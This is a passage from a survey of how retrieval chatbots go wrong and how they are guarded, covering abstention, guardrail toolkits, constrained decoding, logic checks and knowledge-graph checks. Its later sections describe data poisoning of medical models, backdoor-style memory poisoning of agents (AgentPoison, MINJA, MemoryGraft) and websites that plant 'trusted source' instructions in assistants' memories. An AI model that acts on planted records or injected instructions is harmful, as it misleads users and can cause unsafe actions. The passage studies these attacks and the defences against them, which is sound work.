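Even when the system retrieves the right passage, the model may misread it, as Westlaw's tool did with *Second Life*. The task is harder when an answer requires several facts. Joren and colleagues found cases in which the passages contained everything needed but the model failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. In the kettle example, a model might find the $50 threshold and the $55 price and still compare them incorrectly.

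What the model learned in training can also override the passage. Magesh and colleagues consider this a particular danger when a special rule conflicts with a general one, because the training text probably contains far more about the general rule. Training may also explain a wrong answer from Ask Practical Law AI, since decades of legal writing treat the "undue burden" standard as valid. Asked when the standard applies in abortion cases, the tool described it as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model might instead have misread the articles or received unhelpful excerpts.

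Lewis and colleagues observed how retrieved passages and the model's memory mix. Their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. At the first word of each title, the system gave most weight to the passage that contained it. The weights then evened out, which suggested that the model was finishing the title from memory. The plain model could complete the first title from "The Sun" without any passage. Relying on memory did no harm here because the remembered titles were correct. But a model trained on many examples of "returns within 30 days" might write the same for a shop whose retrieved page says 60 days.

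Such overrides appear uncommon when a passage states a fact plainly. With the 2018 Wikipedia, Lewis and colleagues' system named the 2016 leader in only 12% of cases, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed matching up-to-date evidence almost every time. The risk is probably greater when the passage contains an exception or the model has to infer the answer. A shop could therefore write "60 days for all items, replacing the earlier limit of 30" instead of leaving the chatbot to work out which rule applies.

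### Teaching a chatbot to decline

A chatbot that has the wrong passages, or too few, can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, but it first has to recognise that its passages are inadequate. Joren and colleagues' test for "sufficient context" uses only the question and the passages. The passages are sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. For "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence that says Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient.

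Contradictory passages can also make the context insufficient. For the shop with two returns pages, either answer would meet the definition of faithfulness, but a chatbot that applied Joren and colleagues' test would detect the conflict and could refer the customer to an employee.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labeled by whether the supplied passages were sufficient to answer the question. On a set of questions that require several facts, it judged the passages insufficient for 55.4%.

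The models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable because the passages often contained the answer, but Joren and colleagues suspect that any additional text, useful or not, makes a model more confident.

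The researchers combined two signals instead of blocking every answer with insufficient context. The model estimates the probability that its answer is correct, and a smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. A simple statistical formula turns these into a score, and the chatbot abstains if the score falls below a threshold that the developer sets.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The developer then raises the threshold, and the chatbot declines 30 of those questions, of which it would have answered 20 wrongly and 10 correctly. It now answers 70 questions and gets 60 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to about 86%. Ten customers no longer get a correct answer, which may be acceptable for questions about allergies but annoying for questions about opening hours.

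In the experiments, the method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the models chose to answer. Gemma, a small model from Google, gained more than 10% on one set of questions at the strictest settings. On another set, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, using the sufficiency label gave no improvement over using the model's own confidence alone. The researchers also trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". These models often gave more correct answers, but they still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

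Models from late 2025 differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In a test by Cheng and colleagues that let models search the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 22.2% of the questions and was right on 89.7% of those it attempted. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 4.4% and was right on 87.6%. GPT-4.1 declined the fewest, 3.7%, but was right on only 67.1%. Rarely declining is therefore useful if a model usually finds the answer, but dangerous otherwise.

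### Air Canada and New York City

Two public cases show how such errors affect people who have no reason to doubt an official chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers could request the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied well within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

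Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt, and that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the British Columbia tribunal, rejected both arguments. Rivers held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that a customer cannot be expected to know which part is accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

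Air Canada did not disclose how its chatbot worked. The conversation was shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the false sentence may have come from a hand-written template. Either way, the airline had published the correct policy, but the chatbot gave a different one. Software that compared the reply with the page it linked to could have caught the contradiction, and a chatbot that quoted the page word for word would have avoided it. Instead, an employee acknowledged the "misleading words" about three months later, after Moffatt sent a screenshot.

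New York City introduced its MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023, using Microsoft's Azure AI. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who receive Section 8 housing assistance, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*. Employers or landlords who followed this advice could have harmed others as well as themselves. It would have been much safer for the chatbot to decline legal questions and refer people to a city office.

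The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence* (2024) reports that the city left the chatbot running. It quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, who had brought up the Air Canada case in a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, because the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. On the same panel, a partner in a firm that worked on the chatbot praised Kim's team for always asking how to "get to yes" and for not letting concerns slow the project down.

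Nearly two years later, in January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut the chatbot down. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and cited its $500,000 cost as an example of waste when explaining a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. At the end of January the city still had no date for taking it offline, but VICE later reported that Mamdani had discontinued it.

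## Rules and fixed wording around language models, 2022–2026

New York City could have had a lawyer write one fixed reply about tips and another about housing vouchers, so that its chatbot would not have generated its own answers on either subject. AIML already allowed fixed replies, but only to questions whose wording an author had foreseen. With a language model, a developer can let people phrase their questions freely and still restrict the answers.

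### Scripted replies for set topics

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia that sits between the user and the model. Developers write rules for it in Colang, a language that mixes English with programming code. A shop could write:

```
define user ask about returns
  "How long do I have to send something back?"
  "Can I still return these shoes?"
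  "What is your returns policy?"
```

define bot give returns period
  "You can return any item within 60 days."

define flow returns
  user ask about returns
  bot give returns period
```

Suppose a customer types "Is it too late to bring back this kettle?" The software finds the most similar stored example questions, adds them to a prompt and has the model label the new message in the same way. If the model outputs "ask about returns", the software finds the flow that begins with this label and takes its next step. The developer supplied the text for that step, so the customer receives the approved sentence.

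If no flow matches, the model generates the next step and the reply. In an example from Rebedea and colleagues, a travel company has written a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model generates a similar one for a customer who wants a flight. This is useful for bookings, but if a shop has no flow for warranties, the model will improvise answers about them. The shop can add flows that decline whole subjects, but only for subjects it anticipates.

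The model can also choose the wrong label. The researchers tested this on 231 questions from bank customers, covering 77 topics. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, chose the right next step for 83% of them. That figure fell to 73% when the software stored only three example questions per topic, and to 63% with one. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) also concludes that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on its search for similar examples. Newer models probably label questions better, but a customer whose question goes to the wrong flow still receives a true sentence about something else and may take it for an answer.

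The toolkit can check replies that the model composes. One check uses a model to judge whether the reply follows from the retrieved text. In a test that mixed supported answers with similar-looking unsupported ones, two OpenAI models were correct about 80% of the time. Another check generates several answers to the same question and looks for disagreement. On 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined or hedged 65% of the time by itself, and the check raised this to 95%.

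The toolkit made three model calls in a row to label the message, choose the step and write the reply, so an answer took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one from a single call. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

### Blocking forbidden words

In a scripted flow, the model's own replies can still contain anything. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of text generation, every token that a fixed grammar or list does not permit. If p(w) is the model's probability for the next token w, the software replaces it with

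p′(w) = p(w) / Z if w is permitted, and p′(w) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of p over all permitted tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose the shop permits only "30 days" and "60 days" as answers to the question of how long customers have to return an item. The correct answer is 60, but the model leans towards 30. If each number is one token, Z is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and the probabilities change as follows:

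| First token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| You | 0.25 | 0 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0 |

The only permitted token after either number is "days". The customer is now certain to get a well-formed answer, but the chance of the false one has risen from 45% to 75%. Some of the blocked replies, such as "You should ask our staff", might have been harmless. The shop could put a reply like this on the list so that the model can still abstain.

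Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the list permits it and the prompt stays the same. Let Y* be the correct answer and Z* the product of the values of Z at each step on the way to it. The probability of Y* under the constraint is then

P′(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z*.

Each Z is at most 1, so Z* is too, and the division never lowers the probability. In the example it rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The proof gives no protection against false answers, whose probability can also rise. If the shop extends its returns period to 90 days and nobody updates the list, the probability of the correct answer is zero.

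A list can also turn a careful answer into a false one. Suppose the shop takes back earrings only if they are faulty, and the permitted replies are "No" and "Yes, within 60 days". Left to itself, the model would write:

- "Yes, but only if they are faulty" with probability 0.54
- "No" with probability 0.40
- "Yes, within 60 days" with probability 0.06

The list permits both "Yes" and "No" as the first word, so the model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time. The software then blocks "but", and the model has to continue with "within 60 days". As a result, the customer gets this false answer in 60% of cases instead of 6%.

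*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this way of blocking tokens myopic because the software does not look beyond the next token. If the software compared the complete permitted replies instead, it would weigh 0.06 against 0.40 and choose "Yes, within 60 days" only 13% of the time. An exact comparison is easy with two replies but infeasible with a grammar that permits countless sentences, so researchers have developed approximations. Neither blocking tokens one at a time nor comparing complete replies can produce the correct reply about faulty earrings unless the shop adds it to the list.

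### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Most developers use constrained decoding to produce JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned worse when they had to write in such formats. If so, a shop that makes its chatbot answer in JSON might get more wrong answers about who qualifies for a refund.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on writing tasks and on mathematics, science and logic questions, using four output formats. The six open-weight models, which anyone can download, all did worse on average when they had to use a format. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use the format, which lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average. Blocking tokens that would break the format raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. The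 same models reached 61.5% accuracy when they could write freely.

Three newer closed-weight models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when asked to use a format, and sometimes improved. But GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the software enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 59 points in XML, another format with labelled fields. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation. Its predecessor didn't have this problem with the same prompt, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

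Format requirements seem to harm small models most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that managing the format is a substantial part of the work for models with fewer than three billion parameters, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema". *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that the same prompting technique could be neutral for strong models but severely harmful for weaker ones. It also cites a study that found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

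In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models in response to the reports of harm. When they kept the prompt and the expected format the same, blocking tokens consistently maintained or improved accuracy. The largest and most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that ruled out impossible answers. In one task, for example, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the software permitted only four-letter answers.

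The two groups scored answers differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement over blocking. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it in the required format, so better formatting directly raised their scores. Lee and colleagues searched malformed outputs for the answer anyway. Nguyen's scoring is more relevant to a shop whose software must read the answers, and Lee's to one whose customers read them.

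Both groups found that it helps to let the model reason in ordinary language first and format its answer afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, formatting in a separate second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. A shop could let its chatbot reason freely about the returns policy and restrict only the final reply.

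### Answers made of quotations

A list of permitted answers is practical when it is short. With a larger collection of documents, a developer can instead require the chatbot to quote from it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, which backs its answers with quotations from sources. The model marks each quotation with special syntax, and ordinary software checks that the quotation matches the source word for word.

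The quotation is certain to match its source, but software of this kind cannot check whether it supports the answer. The researchers therefore asked people to judge this and trained a reward model to predict their ratings. GopherCite uses the reward model to choose the best of several candidate answers, and the researchers also used it to train the main model further. The system abstains when the predicted rating is too low.

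In GopherCite, the model writes the quotation and an answer of its own to go with it. A stricter design leaves the model only the choice of a passage, and code copies the text from the knowledge base. Suppose the shop stores these sentences:

- r1: You can return most items within 60 days.
- r2: You can return electronics within 30 days.

Constrained decoding limits the model's output to "r1" or "r2", and the software prints the sentence with that label. None of the model's own words reach the customer, so the model cannot change a number or invent a policy.

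It can still choose r1 for a customer who wants to return headphones. Both sentences are true, but the customer will probably conclude that 60 days applies. The shop could store the rule and its exception as a single passage, so the chatbot cannot quote one without the other. Longer passages make this mistake less likely but give the customer more to read.

Quotations also work poorly for answers that combine several facts. In the earlier example of the $55 kettle and free shipping on orders over $50, the chatbot could quote the price and the threshold, but the customer would have to compare them. If the threshold were outdated or planted, the chatbot would still quote it exactly.

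### Translating a policy into logic

When an answer depends on several conditions at once, a program can check it by logical deduction. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The developer first uploads a policy document. The service splits it into short spans, and a language model translates each span into variables and rules in a formal notation. It then merges variables that mean the same thing. For the shop, the result might be:

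```
(=> (and (not isElectronics) (<= days 60)) returnAllowed)
(=> (and isElectronics (<= days 30)) returnAllowed)
(=> (and isElectronics (> days 30)) (not returnAllowed))
```

The arrow means "if … then", so the first rule lets customers return anything except electronics within 60 days. People can then review the rules, either in this notation or in structured English, and test them on sample questions.

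Suppose a customer asks whether they can return shoes after 40 days, and the chatbot drafts the answer "No". Three language models independently translate the exchange into a premise P (the item is not electronic and 40 days have passed) and a conclusion C (the shop does not allow the return). A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, compares the translations. By default, the service proceeds only if all three agree. The solver then combines P with the policy rules M and returns one of these results:

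- Valid: M and P together prove C.
- Invalid: M and P together prove that C is false.
- Satisfiable: C may be true or false, depending on facts that are missing.
- Impossible: P contradicts M.

The first rule implies that the shop allows the return, so the draft answer "No" is invalid. If the customer had written "an item" instead of "shoes", the result would be satisfiable, and the solver would give one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. The chatbot could then ask whether the item is electronic. The solver does not treat a missing fact as false, as a database under the closed-world assumption would.

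An and colleagues show what this can catch with an example based on a park's admission rules. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. The 40% senior discount lowers this to $22.50, a processing fee adds $10, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A chatbot that answers "No, $35.40 is not enough" is still wrong, because visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credit reduces the discount to 25%, which raises the pre-tax total to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of this with credit that costs $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, they spend $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

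### What 99% accuracy means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company still claimed up to 99% accuracy in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The number probably refers to what An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (false answers approved / all answers checked)

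A check that approves nothing scores 100% by this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and also report recall, the share of correct answers that the check approves. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on answers that were false, incomplete or impossible to verify.

| Method | Bad answers approved | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
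|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Language models as judges, three votes | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% |

The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 should have been rejected. The researchers created most of the bad answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition, and they note that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

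A low approval rate may be acceptable if a false promise is expensive and an employee can take over. The chatbot can also revise its answer using the solver's explanation. In a test with customer-facing policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a chat.

### Errors in the translation

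The solver reasons soundly from the translated rules, but those rules can differ from the original policy, as An and colleagues' case study of Ryanair's refund policy shows. The policy states early on that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel, and it lists exceptions later. The language model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions, while another rule granted refunds to passengers who had been denied boarding. When a chatbot correctly answered that such a passenger could have a refund, the service returned "impossible" because the two rules contradicted each other.

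People then spent several hours revising the rules. On 62 test items, recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the number of bad answers approved fell from two to none. The improvement may be somewhat smaller in practice because only about a third of the items were new, and the people revising the rules had run some of the others as they worked. They also found ambiguous wording that they could not settle by translation and that only the airline can clarify. For instance, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it.

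Later research confirms that translation is the weak point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a language model can leave out a clause, add a rule that the policy does not support, or misrepresent a condition. *FOL-Proof* (2026) examined 3,000 translations into logic by language models. Only 692 matched the reference translation. Another 1,288 were malformed, which software can easily detect. The remaining 1,020 did not match but were well-formed, so a solver would have accepted them as input. The paper's checker agreed with the reference on 99.7% of the translations, so software can find many such errors, at least on a benchmark.

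Constrained decoding can ensure that a translation is well formed, but not that it is correct. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) used a grammar to turn written data-access rules into code and found that the grammar did not make the model more accurate. The remaining errors were misreadings of the policy, and a second check found 26 of 31.

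Even the reference translations may be unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found so many ambiguities and inconsistencies in the usual test sets for another type of logic that it removed 48.43% of the data. On the strictest remaining sets, its system translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences correctly. Translation is therefore much more reliable when the original wording is clear, and a shop may gain as much from rewriting its policy as from using a better model.

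A result of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service might approve if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the developer has to decide what the chatbot does with them. If the shop uploads its old policy, the solver will prove that customers have only 30 days, which follows from that policy but is out of date.

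### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

Most medical questions have no rulebook like the written policies that govern refunds, but a developer can check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. One such system picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags those that match no relationship in the graph.

Alber, Yang and colleagues developed this check against falsehoods that a model has absorbed in training in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They first simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and then trained models on the result.

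*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that a cheap, technically simple poisoning attack raised harmful completions by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as before on standard tests. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, reports that the most popular open-source tests for medical models could not detect the poisoning, so a hospital could buy a poisoned model with excellent scores. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that neither retrieval-augmented generation nor further training fixed the problem.

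The graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 85.7%. In a hospital where harmful outputs are rare, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the warnings.

The check works almost in real time and does not need a second language model to judge the answer. But it depends on the graph being complete and up to date. The check may flag a true statement about a new drug that nobody has added yet, or pass an outdated recommendation that nobody has removed. A claim can also match the graph and still be dangerous for a particular patient, for example if the patient is allergic to a drug that does treat the disease.

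*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases, but says hostile instructions in retrieved web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing problem than poisoned training data. Attackers can also target the knowledge base. Developers build many biomedical knowledge graphs from published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether an attacker could exploit this with text written by a language model. If a false relationship enters a graph this way, a check against that graph will approve outputs that repeat it.

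## Memories written during conversations, 2023–2026

To plant a falsehood in a knowledge graph built from published papers, an attacker has to get a text into the collection of papers. A chatbot with persistent memory saves information from its conversations, so anyone whose words reach it may be able to plant one. Developers accept this risk because memory is useful. For example, a customer who has given their shoe size once does not have to give it again.

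### How a note enters and returns

BlenderBot 2, an experimental chatbot from Meta, has a simple memory. For each message, a small model writes either a short summary or a marker for "nothing to save". The software stores up to 100 summaries as plain text. Before each reply, it gives the main model the five most relevant summaries along with the recent conversation. Other systems work by session instead of by message. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests attacks on a set-up that writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next one begins.

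A claim can lose its source when the model summarises it. Suppose a customer writes, "A friend told me you take returns for 90 days." The model might save this as "Returns accepted for 90 days", and when it reads the note months later, nothing marks the claim as hearsay. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. Because the model has rewritten the outside text in its own words, the result looks like one of its own harmless memories, and a filter that inspects the wording finds nothing wrong.

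### The BlenderBot 2 experiment

In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone with brief access to BlenderBot 2 could make it repeat falsehoods to its regular user later. Meta had trained the model that writes the chatbot's memory notes on conversations in which people talked about themselves, so it mostly saved personal details. It wrote notes for only 5.3% of 7,178 statements from a collection of COVID-19 rumours, but for 93.2% when the researchers put a sentence about a favourite ice cream in front of each statement. They then paired 10 personal sentences with 15 false claims, and the note contained the falsehood in 114 of the 150 combinations.

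For each of these 114, the researchers sent the message five times, which could fill all five places in the list of notes the chatbot reads. They then had a long conversation with it on other subjects, which produced another 60 to 70 notes, and finally asked a question on the topic of the false claim. For comparison, they ran the same conversations without the planted message. The table shows the share of replies that contained the falsehood.

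| Set-up | Nothing planted | False note planted |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 13.3% | 59.4% |
| Memory and internet search | 20.3% | 50.8% |

When the chatbot had memory but no internet search, it repeated the falsehood about 4.5 times as often with the planted note as without it. (The paper's "445% more often" should be 345%.) Internet search reduced the effect, but not always. When asked for a cure for COVID-19, the chatbot named the planted drug, hydroxychloroquine, in 98% of trials with or without search, and never without the planted note.

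With memory only, the chatbot repeated the planted claim about aliens in 84% of trials when asked "What does Area 51 contain?" but in only 4% when asked "Does Area 51 contain aliens?" A user who suspects the falsehood and asks about it directly is therefore less likely to be told it than one who has never heard of it.

Sending each message five times made the attack stronger than a single remark would have been. Atkins and colleagues suggest deleting duplicate notes, but point out that an attacker could vary the personal sentence. They also propose filtering out known misinformation and verifying the user's identity before saving anything. They tested none of these defences in the experiment. They also tried the public version of BlenderBot 3, which had a filter for sensitive topics. Their original claims no longer worked, probably because of the filter, but the chatbot still repeated false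 claims about public figures that were too obscure to be on any list.

### Agents that learn from their own records

A language-model agent is a program in which a model plans tasks, such as looking up a patient's prescription, and uses tools to carry them out. Many agents save records of completed tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. A false record can then change what the agent does as well as what it states.

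Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed an attacker with a lot of access, who could write a few records directly into the memory and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. They tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical records agent. With the trigger present, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests, and 62.6% of tests ended with the effect the attacker wanted, such as a collision. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. Requests without the trigger worked almost as well as before, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. The attack still succeeded in 47–62% of tests against two defences, blocking oddly worded requests and rephrasing all requests.

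*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs much less access. An ordinary user can carry it out, as long as all users share one memory. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to write a false record itself, such as one that confuses two patients. This worked for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, and the agent then gave the result the attacker wanted for 76.8% of other users' later questions on the targeted subject.

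Genuine records can dilute the false ones. On one set of hospital data, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of genuine questions rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on other hospital data and in an online shop. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that existing genuine memories dramatically weaken such attacks. However, its experiments used the same hospital data on which Dong and colleagues saw the large fall, so the protection may not extend to an online shop.

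Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for malicious questions. With an instruction written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 on one hospital dataset but none in the shop. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 in the shop, and on the hospital dataset it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 genuine questions.

In Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker supplies a document containing code, which the agent runs while reading. The code adds records of supposedly successful tasks to the agent's memory, and these records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on data. The planted records made up 10 of the 110 in memory but 23 of the 48 that the agent retrieved for twelve ordinary requests. The study counted only retrievals, so it does not show how often the agent would have followed the bad advice. Srivastava and He propose that agents cryptographically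 sign their own records and ignore unsigned ones, but they did not test this defense.

### Websites that write to assistants' memories

Companies have started using similar methods for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, which open the reader's AI assistant with a message already filled in. Some of these messages ask for a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 different messages of this kind, from 31 companies, in links from 60 days of email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools make such buttons easy to add.

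These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant saved the note, and it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

A note that recommends a website can make the assistant more likely to repeat falsehoods from that site, even if the note itself isn't false. Microsoft warns that an assistant might extend its trust to the comments and forum posts there, which anyone can write. The buttons also complicate any defence that records who said what. They put their message in the box where the user types, so the software would probably attribute it to the user.

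### Filtering notes and ranking them by source

Many defences try to recognise a bad note by its content. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this approach on Aegis, memory software from Karunanidhi's own company. The attack used plain false statements, such as a wrong number of music playlists, written as ordinary conversation. They made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's filters had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but they rejected none of the 360 false statements. To detect a wrong number of playlists, a filter would need the correct number for comparison.

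Comparing stored memories with one another is also of limited use. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an existing method for doing this compares lines of reasoning, which a memory of plain facts does not contain.

Aegis also labels each note with the channel it came through and prefers trusted channels. Leaving out some smaller terms, it ranks notes by

score = a × similarity + b × trust,

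where similarity measures how closely the note matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside material such as web pages. An outside note therefore outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × b / a.

With the original settings, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, that margin is 0.175. The planted notes reused the questions' wording, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, and accuracy recovered only to 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed the settings to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%.

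The wider margin also excluded true information. In another test, where nobody had planted anything and the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy was 85.8% without the ranking by source and 4.2% with it. With the ranking, the chatbot almost always abstained instead of answering falsely, but this made it useless. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that may come from outside, rather than letting the software exclude them entirely, but has not built this.

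### Asking the user before acting

Software can also use the labels to decide when a person must confirm something. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. Some documents contained planted details, such as a false bank account for a supplier, and a user later asked the assistant to make a payment. In one condition the assistant had no defence. In another it was told which notes came from the user and which from outside documents. In the last, the software enforced these labels by keeping the two kinds of notes apart, giving priority to what the user had said, and asking for confirmation before an outside note could affect a payment. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

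| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, much of the difference between models came from what each one saved. Llama saved something from every planted document and Claude Haiku from very few, but Haiku also saved only three of eight genuine bank accounts. When a model saw labelled notes from both the user and an outside source and used one of them, it always used the user's. Llama and GPT-6.1 Terra mostly failed when only the outside note was available.

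Enforcement depends on the person who confirms. The simulated user approved one in ten false details, which accounts for all of Llama's remaining errors. When the user approved half of them, Llama's error rate rose to 15.3%. Motwani did not test real people, who may become careless if the assistant often asks for confirmation. The planted texts were also simple and fixed, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

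With no attacker present and enforcement on, the assistant correctly completed 86% of requests without involving the user, whichever model it used. This was 3 to 14 percentage points lower than without enforcement. Each genuine outside detail typically required one question to the user, and the software then stored the answer as the user's own statement.

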